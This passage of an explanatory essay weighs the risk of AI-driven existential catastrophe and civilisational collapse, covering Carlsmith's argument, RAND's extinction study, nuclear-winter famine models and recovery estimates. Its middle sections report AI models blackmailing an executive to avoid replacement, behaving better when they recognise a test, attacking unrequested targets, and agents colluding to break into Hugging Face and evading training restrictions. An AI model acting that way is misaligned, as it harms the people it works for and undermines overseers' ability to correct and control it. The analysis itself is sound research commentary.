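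Carlsmith gives the alignment premise a probability of only 40%. He thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions, but he argues that developers only need it to behave well under the conditions it will actually meet. They can train against bad behaviour, restrict the system's access and test it before release. He also expects smaller accidents to provide warnings before any failure costs $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

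Even a failure on that scale is far from the loss of all human control. Governments could ban certain systems, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. Carlsmith thinks such corrections could fail if AI improves too quickly, if safer systems cost more and lose out to riskier ones, or if a system behaves well until it has a realistic chance of success.

He argues that many AI systems could collectively gain power, partly by selling useful services. His argument does not depend on a single system or a sudden leap in ability.

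### How much the estimate moves

Small changes to the probabilities change the result a lot. If each of the first five is 10 percentage points higher, the product rises from 5.1% to 12%. If each is 10 points lower, it falls to 1.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he warned readers not to put much weight on the exact number.

The number of premises can also bias the answer. Someone who is reluctant to assign any premise a probability above 80% will get at most 26% from six premises (0.8⁶) but up to 51% from three (0.8³). Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but he had chosen the figures to be consistent with his earlier ones, so this was not an independent check. Catastrophes can happen even if one of his premises is false, for example if a less capable system seeks power. He would add a percentage point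 or two for such cases.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, written in 2025 before he joined the AI company, he put the chance of AI destroying humanity's future in double digits. This later estimate has no 2070 deadline and covers more than the original six-premise scenario.

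If the first two premises were certain and the others kept their 2021 values, the result would be 9.9%, less than double the original estimate. Confidence that companies will build these systems is therefore not enough to justify a much higher estimate, which also requires more pessimism about aligning the systems or correcting their failures.

### People who use AI to cause a catastrophe

Carlsmith's calculation leaves out misuse, in which an AI system does what a dangerous person asks. A government, terrorist group or individual might use AI to start a pandemic or attack power grids. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* separates biological misuse into a hazard (a model with dangerous capabilities), an event (the release of a weapon) and a consequence (mass injury and death). AI companies mostly test for the hazard, but the event also requires intent,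 materials and practical skill.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientifically trained members and an intent to kill in the 1990s, but its biological attacks failed. It killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. If AI can supply the laboratory skill the cult lacked, a similar group could be much more dangerous.

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represented part of the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

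That was about four people against five, and a trial this small would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the completion rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

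The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It did not test people who already had laboratory training, and nobody has published a comparable trial of 2026 models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons.

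The evidence of misuse is more direct for computer attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in attacks on about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

But stealing information is much easier than causing a collapse. When attackers disrupted Ukraine's electricity supply in 2015, about 230,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. To make a country collapse, attackers would have to disable essential services faster than engineers could repair or bypass them, and keep doing so for weeks or months. A global collapse would require this across much of the world.

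### What has to fail at each step

In their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki ask which safeguards would have to fail before AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In one version of the decisive route, developers fail to align a system, their tests miss the problem, technical limits don't contain it and governments don't prevent its use. People then fail to stop it in time, and society fails to limit its losses or recover from them.

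Each step needs its own evidence. An experiment in which a model deceives its user is evidence about alignment, but cannot show whether a company would release that model or whether engineers could shut it down. Studies of cascading blackouts show that failures can spread, but not that an AI system would start one or that society could never recover.

The steps also differ between routes. In misuse, the system may do exactly what its user wants, so aligning it with the user's wishes offers no protection. One cause can weaken several safeguards at once. For example, a company under pressure to beat a competitor might shorten its tests, give its system wider access and delay shutting it down.

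An off switch, often suggested as the simplest safeguard, can work for a system on known machines, according to Sienicki and Sienicki. But they warn that turning off one copy may leave others running or fail to reverse actions that other people and software have already taken. If a hospital depends on the system, shutting it down may itself cause harm. Operators therefore need to detect the danger early, know what to switch off and have another way to provide essential services.

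Sienicki and Sienicki also separate existential outcomes that involve an AI-caused catastrophe from those that do not. If C is the catastrophe and E an existential outcome,

P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E without C),

where Q is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome once the catastrophe has happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that P(C) is 10%, Q is 95% and the chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe is 1%. The total is 0.5% + 1% = 1.5%, so most of the existential risk comes from futures without the catastrophe. Preparing for disasters would not reduce that part unless it also helped people keep control of AI.

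Nobody has measured these probabilities, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates. They suggest measuring narrower quantities first, such as how often overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and how often an intervention then works.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

For its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a team at RAND, an American research organisation, assumed that AI might try to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed. Lead researcher Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team set out to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

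The three researchers worked through scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate warming of the planet:

- **Nuclear war:** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive.
- **Pandemics:** They could not rule out extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, so AI would also have to reach isolated survivors.
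- **Deliberate warming:** They concluded that enough of certain very potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. However, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as finding it "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect".

In all three scenarios, AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control important physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people, and be able to keep running without human maintenance. The last requirement is especially hard to meet, because a pandemic that killed most people would also stop the power stations and data centres that AI depends on. The RAND team concluded that extinction would not happen by accident in any of these scenarios.

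The study is useful because the team looked for a physical mechanism instead of assuming that a sufficiently intelligent system would find one. But examining three scenarios cannot rule out others, and the team deliberately excluded disasters short of extinction. RAND would therefore not count a nuclear war that left a few hundred million survivors, although it could be a global collapse under almost any definition.

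In *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on AI risk, objected that AI could take control without killing everyone. It noted that the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. It argued that an AI system in control could later cause extinction by any means available.

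This is a good objection to treating RAND's result as a limit on all existential risk, because permanent disempowerment does not require mass death. The historical comparison is weaker. The German army had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days and had soldiers who could occupy the country after the surrender, whereas an AI system would need robots or obedient people to enforce its control. The Observatory suggests that it could hire or manipulate people, but that claim also needs evidence.

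### How capable the systems have become

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates their "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's estimates rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. In 2026 the estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. A correction in March lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

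Completing a task half the time may not be enough for a takeover. A plan that needed five such tasks to all work on the first attempt would succeed about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A system that could detect its mistakes and try again would do much better, unless a mistake alerted its operators.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Hacking is one of the powerful abilities on Carlsmith's list. His 65% for building very capable systems now looks low, with more than forty years left before his deadline. His 80% for incentives also looks low, since Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, much of it in AI data centres.

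None of this is direct evidence that such systems would seek power. The same ability to complete long tasks could make them better at medical research or at finding security flaws before criminals do.

### Tests for deceptive behaviour

Researchers test alignment partly by giving a model a goal and an opportunity to break the rules. In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, emails given to the model showed that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

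The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so these percentages do not measure how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. But the tests may understate the danger if models behave better when they recognise a test. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that it believed the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

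In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, reported that special training had reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of cases. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warned in 2025 against reading too much into this kind of evidence. They compared it to the work of 1970s researchers who claimed to have taught apes language but relied on striking anecdotes and interpreted the animals' behaviour too generously. They wanted experiments with proper controls and clear hypotheses.

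A later AISI test, reported in September 2026, measured a model's actions instead of its explanations. The institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In a simulation, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the safeguards were off, the result does not measure how the released product behaves, but it is evidence that a more capable model can also go outside its instructions more often.

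### The intrusions of 2026

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking by AI systems and described the evidence as concerning but inconclusive. By 2026, several AI systems had gained unauthorised access to real computers.

The largest known case happened between 11 and 13 July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were meant to work in isolation but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

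At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth case in September, the same month that OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

These events support one part of Carlsmith's argument. Systems with a narrow goal gained unauthorised access because it was useful for that goal, as he expected power-seeking systems to do. But there is no public evidence that they were trying to gain lasting control over people, and the known damage was far below $1 trillion. The attack on Hugging Face also took place during a test, whereas Carlsmith's damage premise concerns systems that companies have put into use.

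The incidents also provide evidence about detection and intervention. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The company then contained the agents and paused some training for two weeks. On 20 September, another agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and soon announced a wider pause. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

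People regained control each time, and companies accepted some commercial cost to reduce the danger. But they acted after the systems had already crossed a boundary, and the first pause did not prevent another failure. The wider political response has been weak so far. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House agreement on internal controls and outside audits, which has no legal force.

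| Premise | Evidence by October 2026 | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable planning systems are feasible | Longer tasks and advanced hacking | Reliable independent work over months |
| Companies have strong incentives to build them | Very large investments | Whether the incentives would survive a major disaster |
| Systems that seek power unintentionally can look attractive to use | Deception tests and unauthorised intrusions | Whether better training and controls can prevent this in more capable systems |
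| Their power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | Only much smaller incidents | Damage anywhere near this scale |
| They permanently disempower humanity | No direct evidence, and people contained the known incidents | Whether people could stop a much more capable system |
| This would be an existential catastrophe | A judgement about what makes the future valuable | No experiment could settle it |

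### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest general case against the decisive route in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies need longer to make reliable products, and their customers need longer still to reorganise their work. Factories, for example, took about forty years to make full use of electric power.

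Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the step in the argument from capability to power. They expect organisations to give AI important responsibilities only after it has worked reliably in less important roles. A system that pursued its goals recklessly would therefore usually fail while the consequences were still small. Engineers would also have many ways to control it, such as limited permissions, audits and automatic shut-offs, without having to outthink it at every moment.

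They argue similarly that developers cannot reliably prevent every misuse of a general-purpose model, because the same request may be innocent in one context and dangerous in another. They conclude that governments should concentrate on protecting the targets, for example by fixing vulnerable software and monitoring for new diseases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The recent persuasion trials are some evidence against this, although they required very little of participants.

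The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in 2025 that people were already using AI in medicine, law and other sensitive fields without waiting for institutions to approve it. Members of the two camps later agreed in a joint statement that AI able to do almost everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when such systems will exist, and how quickly organisations will adopt them.

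Evidence from 2026 on the speed of AI adoption is mixed. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, which is consistent with gradual adoption. Anthropic, by contrast, says that AI wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its products and systems in May 2026. Slow adoption outside AI companies may give hospitals and banks time to adapt, but it offers less protection if the dangerous system is inside an AI company.

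The intrusions also expose a weakness in the argument that systems will have to earn responsibility, because the agents got into Hugging Face's computers without anyone giving them access. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably reply that better isolation and properly configured tests would have prevented much of the harm, and that the companies learned from relatively small failures. The incidents make it harder to assume that companies will use ordinary safety measures well, but they don't show that such measures cannot work.

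### Whether AI can rapidly improve itself

Some versions of the decisive route assume that AI will design better AI, which will design still better AI, until it is far beyond human control. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that this process would probably slow down, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s.

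Thorstad adds that large increases in computing power often produce only modest gains in performance, as they have in chess and weather forecasting. Progress could also depend on something that faster thinking cannot supply, such as electricity, new chips or the results of slow experiments.

A simple model shows when diminishing returns would stop an explosion. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the total research done so far, with A = Rʳ. If AI does all the research and works faster as it improves, the speed of research is proportional to A. Each doubling of quality then takes

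2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes a year, the time needed for ten doublings, which would multiply quality about a thousandfold, depends heavily on r:

| r | Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the one before | About 25 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter than the one before | About 6 years |

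Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that r may be above 1 for AI software, but estimates are very uncertain. Progress could therefore accelerate despite diminishing returns, if smarter AI researchers more than compensate for harder problems. The model leaves out Thorstad's other bottlenecks. If experiments require more chips than companies can obtain, progress could slow even with r above 1.

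Evidence from 2026 has not resolved the question. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, although the company used its own models to make the ratings. In a small independent study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research projects, but the original researchers rejected the results of both.

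Wider progress has not clearly accelerated this year either. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, and the best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. This supports Thorstad for now, but the large increase in AI-led research is very recent and may take time to affect new models. His case will become stronger if AI takes over more of the research and the index keeps rising at the same pace, while faster growth in the index would strengthen the case for rapid self-improvement.

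Carlsmith's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, so it would still hold even if Thorstad were right. However, slower progress would give people more time to notice and correct failures, which should lower the probability of permanent disempowerment.

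## Whether a collapse would be permanent

According to the EA Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord counts unrecoverable collapse as one of the three main types of existential catastrophe, along with extinction and a permanent dystopia. A global collapse from which humanity recovers, even after a thousand years, is not an existential catastrophe.

Another philosopher, Derek Parfit, argued that human extinction would be a far greater tragedy than the death of 99% of people because it would also rule out all future generations, as 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* explains. His argument assumes that the surviving 1% would rebuild. The essay *Irrecoverable collapse* points out that if they never did, the loss of future lives could be nearly as large as in extinction.

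Suppose, with invented figures, that this century has a 10% chance of a global collapse and a 0.2% chance of direct extinction. If 5% of collapses were permanent, collapse would add 0.5 percentage points to existential risk, more than twice as much as direct extinction.

To recover, survivors would have to keep their numbers up, restore farming and government, and rebuild industry. The evidence is weakest on rebuilding industry, which has started from scratch only once.

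### Keeping enough people alive

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. By collapse she means that nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power and effective government, fail for more than six months. She considered three cases:

| Initial deaths | Other damage | People left | Her view of extinction |
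|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | The same but worse, plus biological weapons | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people are left. These are informed judgements based on interviews, popular books and simple calculations.

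The smallest viable population is the number of people needed to avoid dying out through inbreeding or bad luck. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000. A 2007 review of estimates for 212 animal and plant species found a higher median of about 4,200, which is still only one in two million of the people alive today. A smaller group could still survive. Rodriguez notes that some 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although those founders had a much larger society around them.

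Her main reason for optimism is that survivors would live in many scattered groups. If each of n groups has a probability p of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is pⁿ. For 8 million survivors and a very pessimistic p of 99%, the result depends on the size of the groups:

| People per group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 0.03% |
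| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group of 100,000 would have a 99% chance of dying out. The more doubtful assumption is that the groups would survive or die out independently of one another. If there were a 5% chance that a single cause, such as a persistent disease, would kill every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were.

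Survivors would also need the skills to feed themselves. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for centuries, because they did not know how to hunt there. But Rodriguez estimates that 1 to 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers. She also expects leftover food and supplies to keep some of the others alive for one to ten years while they learn.

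### Nuclear winter and famine

The best-modelled shock of this severity is nuclear war. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, simulated how the soot would change the climate, then used the results in models of crops and fisheries. Five of their six scenarios represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the sixth represents a war between the United States and Russia.

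| Soot, million tonnes | Weapons | Direct deaths, millions | People without food after two years, millions | Share of world population without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 | 255 | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 52 | 926 | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 97 | 1,426 | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 127 | 2,081 | 31% |
| 47 | 500 | 164 | 2,512 | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 | 5,341 | 80% |

The study's percentages are shares of the 2010 population of 6.7 billion. Famine deaths alone would pass the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe at between 5 and 16 million tonnes of soot, and the 25% threshold at between 27 and 37 million. In the worst case, the world's crops would provide about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war, according to CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*, and the effects on the climate would last about a decade. Even so, roughly a billion people would survive, far more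 than the smallest viable population.

To estimate deaths from lost harvests, Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade stops and that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock. In their model, each country then gives as many people as possible a minimum ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day, and the rest starve. Assuming that farmers do not switch to hardier crops makes the estimated toll too high, while assuming that they still have fuel and fertiliser and that damage to the ozone layer does not harm their crops makes it too low.

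The largest dispute is about the soot. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, contrasts the study with work by Jon Reisner and colleagues, who predicted that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely. Robock and colleagues replied that Reisner's team had simulated a suburb with too little to burn. In 2025 a committee of the US National Academies found large uncertainties at nearly every step, including how much material would burn and how high the smoke would rise. The famine estimates are therefore good evidence of what a given amount of soot could do, but weaker evidence of the effects of a particular war. The review describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly.

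### Resilient foods and island refuges

Resilient foods are foods that people could still produce with little sunlight, such as seaweed, mushrooms, cold-tolerant crops, sugar made from wood and protein from bacteria. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* describes balanced diets of such foods for the worst of these nuclear winters. In 2024 Florian Ulrich Jehn and colleagues estimated that seaweed farms could meet the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand within 9 to 14 months. Much of the seaweed would have to become animal feed or fuel, because it contains too much iodine for people to eat in large amounts.

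Other ideas are at an earlier stage. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* screened a concentrate made from red maple leaves for toxins.

Seaweed farms need ropes and boats, and bacterial protein needs factories. The nutrition study lists damage to industry, energy and trade among its major uncertainties. Resilient foods could therefore do more to stop a famine from becoming a collapse than to feed people after a collapse.

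Islands could serve as refuges because oceans moderate the cold and keep out refugees and disease. In 2022 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island countries and found Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most promising.

*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* models New Zealand without any foreign trade. In the most severe nuclear winter, the country's current output of frost-resistant crops would fall 71% short of feeding its people. That figure excludes meat and milk, most of which New Zealand normally exports, so it does not mean most New Zealanders would starve. Fuel for machinery may be a greater weakness, since the country closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports its refined fuel.

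### Restoring farming and government

Recovery times in history range from a decade to more than a millennium, depending on what has to recover. According to the video channel A Happier World, which summarised a chapter of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hiroshima regained its population within about ten years of the atomic bombing, Europe's population took about two centuries to recover from the Black Death, and Rome's did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s.

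None of these is a close precedent for a global collapse. Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and Europe's governments had survived the plague. Rome's population took so long to recover partly because the city was no longer the capital of an empire, so it is a poor measure of how long Italians went without adequate food or government.

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) uses radiocarbon dates to trace population declines over 30,000 years, since more dated remains from a period suggest that more people were alive. Most declines lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest about 2,000. Populations that had suffered frequent declines resisted later ones better and recovered from them more readily.

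In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn (2024) infers from prehistoric villages that modern civilisation might recover slowly, because it has had little practice at recovering. This is a large extrapolation, since modern society has libraries and engineers that those villages lacked.

Jehn also estimates how long a complete restart would take. He allows about 2,000 years to get from foraging to established farming, 2,500 years from there to a complex pre-industrial state, and 500 years to industry. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The 2,500-year estimate comes from 23 regional histories in the Seshat databank, while the other two are based on much less evidence. All three estimates describe societies that succeeded in favourable conditions, so they do not measure how likely success is.

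Survivors could probably start with farming rather than foraging, because they would already have domesticated seeds and animals, whereas early farmers needed many generations to turn wild grasses into productive wheat. Farming began independently in several parts of the world soon after the last ice age, and states later formed in many of those places. This is good evidence that farming and states would both return if the climate remained suitable.

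### Rebuilding industry

The Industrial Revolution happened only once, in Britain, and other countries then copied it. Historians disagree about whether Song dynasty China came close in the eleventh century, so nobody can tell from the historical record whether industrialisation was likely or happened by luck.

Britain also had coal near the surface, and A Happier World warns that the world's easily accessible coal is disappearing fast. *Irrecoverable collapse* goes further and claims that people have already used up the easily reached fossil fuels. This is an exaggeration, since open pits in Wyoming and Montana still supply about two-fifths of US coal. Most near-surface deposits in long-settled countries are gone, though, and survivors might not be able to reach those that remain.

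Charcoal could replace some of the coal, and Brazil still makes iron with it. But the historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal England and Wales used in 1850 would have required about 48 million acres of woodland, roughly 1.3 times their land area. A small population in a large forested country could rely on charcoal for a while. Charcoal therefore looks sufficient to restart metalworking, but it is doubtful that it could support growth on the scale of Britain's.

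Metals would be less of a problem. Rich ores are scarcer than they were in 1750, but ruined cities would contain huge quantities of refined steel, copper and aluminium. Survivors could also salvage generators and learn from broken machines.

Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, a draft she wrote by 2020 and published more than two years later. About 80,000 of them are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books there could last for centuries.

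People can lose a skill even when they are surrounded by things made with it. Rodriguez mentions islanders in Vanuatu who forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, and Europeans who went without Roman concrete for well over a thousand years. A manual cannot teach everything a surgeon or machinist knows, and small groups have fewer people who can pass on such knowledge. People may also forget the language their books are written in.

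Her estimate of the recovery time starts from a guess that industry would normally appear about 10,000 years after farming. She then multiplies the speed of recovery by five factors:

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Books and examples | 1.1 | 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 | 10 |
| Reluctance to use technology | 0.9 | 1 |
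| All five together | 2.7 | 90 |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives a recovery time of about 100 to 3,700 years. A pessimistic starting point of 90,000 years gives 1,000 to 33,000 years. Most of the speed-up comes from surviving institutions, a factor Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without that factor, the first range becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

Rodriguez puts the chance of eventual recovery between 97% and 99.99%, but the only obstacle she includes is extinction from natural causes before recovery. She leaves out a permanent shortage of fuel, a population that stays small, and another war. She warned when she published the draft that parts were probably wrong, and said that long-lasting climate change had made her more pessimistic.

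*Irrecoverable collapse* adds that populations do not grow automatically. If 800,000 survivors increased by 1% a year, they would reach 8 billion in about 930 years, but at 0.1% a year they would take more than 9,000. Birth rates today are low mainly in societies with schools, cities and contraception, and a collapse would destroy much of this. Hunger and disease are therefore a more plausible limit on population growth than people choosing small families.

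### Weapons and bad governments

Kemp is more pessimistic than Rodriguez. In a 2025 interview with *The Guardian*, he said that elites often fight to regain control during a collapse, and that they once did so with swords or muskets but now have nuclear weapons. He added that most people can no longer return easily to farming. According to *The people's history of collapse*, his book describes a similar problem in the past, when regions that had specialised in one crop suffered badly after long-distance trade ended.

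Many nuclear weapons would lose much of their power without maintenance after a collapse, because they contain tritium, half of which decays every 12 years. But their plutonium and uranium last far longer, and a recovering state could reuse this material before it had rebuilt most of its industry.

Haydn Belfield, who wrote a 2023 book chapter on recovery, thinks that both extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are unlikely, though nobody can rule them out. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he says it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. A society could rebuild its factories under a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove, which would be an existential catastrophe even though the collapse had ended. Many brutal governments have followed breakdowns in the past, but none has been permanent.

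### A simulation that always includes recovery

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years, running each 200 times. In their model, a civilisation starts with a stock of resources R₀ and uses δ units a year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, which has probability h each year. It then lies dormant for r_d years, after which the stock returns to a fraction r_f of its original size. Collapse here means that technological activity stops, which is different from failing to meet basic needs.

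In seven of the ten futures, civilisation collapsed in every run. Across all ten, it was active for between 38% and 100% of the time. Blanco and colleagues conclude that the rate of resource use and the fraction of resources restored after a collapse usually matter most, and that using fewer resources may do at least as much good as preventing disasters.

Much of this follows directly from the inputs. The two futures that never collapsed have no resource use and no random disasters. The lowest activity comes from a future called "Living with the Land", which starts with 600 units, uses 2.5 a year and has no disasters either. The first collapse therefore comes after 600/2.5 = 240 years. Each recovery takes 100 years and restores 10% of the stock, enough for 24 years of activity. Six such recoveries fit into the remaining time, so civilisation is active for

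240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years,

or 38% of the total.

Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that their values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". They also found that the amount of technology surviving a collapse had a negligible effect, but this result was inevitable because technology in their model doesn't affect resource use, disasters or recovery.

The simulation cannot show whether a collapse would be permanent, because the stock always returns to the same level after the dormant period, however many collapses occur. That assumption could fit forests and soils, which can regrow, but not coal, which is gone once burnt. A model that addressed permanence would need to allow for recovery to fail, and would need evidence about how often that happens.

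### How the routes differ

The routes to collapse would leave survivors in different conditions, and the claims about them have very different support:

| Route | What evidence supports | What rests on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Much of the warming would last for many centuries | It would prevent farming or industry from returning |
| Loss of trust | Distrust can last for generations | People would eventually cooperate well enough to rebuild |
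| Hostile AI | AI agents have broken into computers without permission | An AI system would survive the collapse and block recovery |

Among the possible lasting obstacles to recovery, climate change has the best physical evidence. According to the IPCC, between 15% and 40% of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023), Kemp reports that six of 16 climate tipping elements, including the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, are likely to tip at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming. Survivors would therefore face rising seas and shifting rainfall without modern seeds, forecasts or trade. But farmers already work in climates as different as Finland's and Sudan's, so warming of about 3 °C seems more likely to slow recovery and move it towards the poles than to prevent it.

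A collapse through lost trust would leave farms, mines, libraries and power stations in place unless fighting destroyed them, so it would be the easiest of the three to recover from physically. Distrust can persist, though. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found in 2011 that Africans whose ancestors suffered most from slave raids were still less trusting more than a century after the slave trade ended. Those societies nevertheless have governments, markets and schools, so low trust does not have to make collapse permanent.

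A hostile AI could be the worst case because, unlike a drought, it might act to stop survivors from rebuilding so that it could stay in control. But a collapse that destroyed industry could disable the AI too, as the RAND team's work suggests. To keep people from recovering, it would have to maintain its own industry with robots or obedient workers. No experiment or incident has shown an AI system doing this. If one could, the result would probably be closer to people permanently losing power in a working world than to a ruined world.

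## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Because there are no past global collapses to count, some researchers ask well-informed people for probabilities and combine the answers. This lets them compare the risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics on one scale, but the figures are opinions that change with who is asked and how the question is worded.

### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

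A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred such forecasts, anyone can check whether rain followed about 70% of them. Tournament organisers often use the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters can expect to do best by stating what they really believe.

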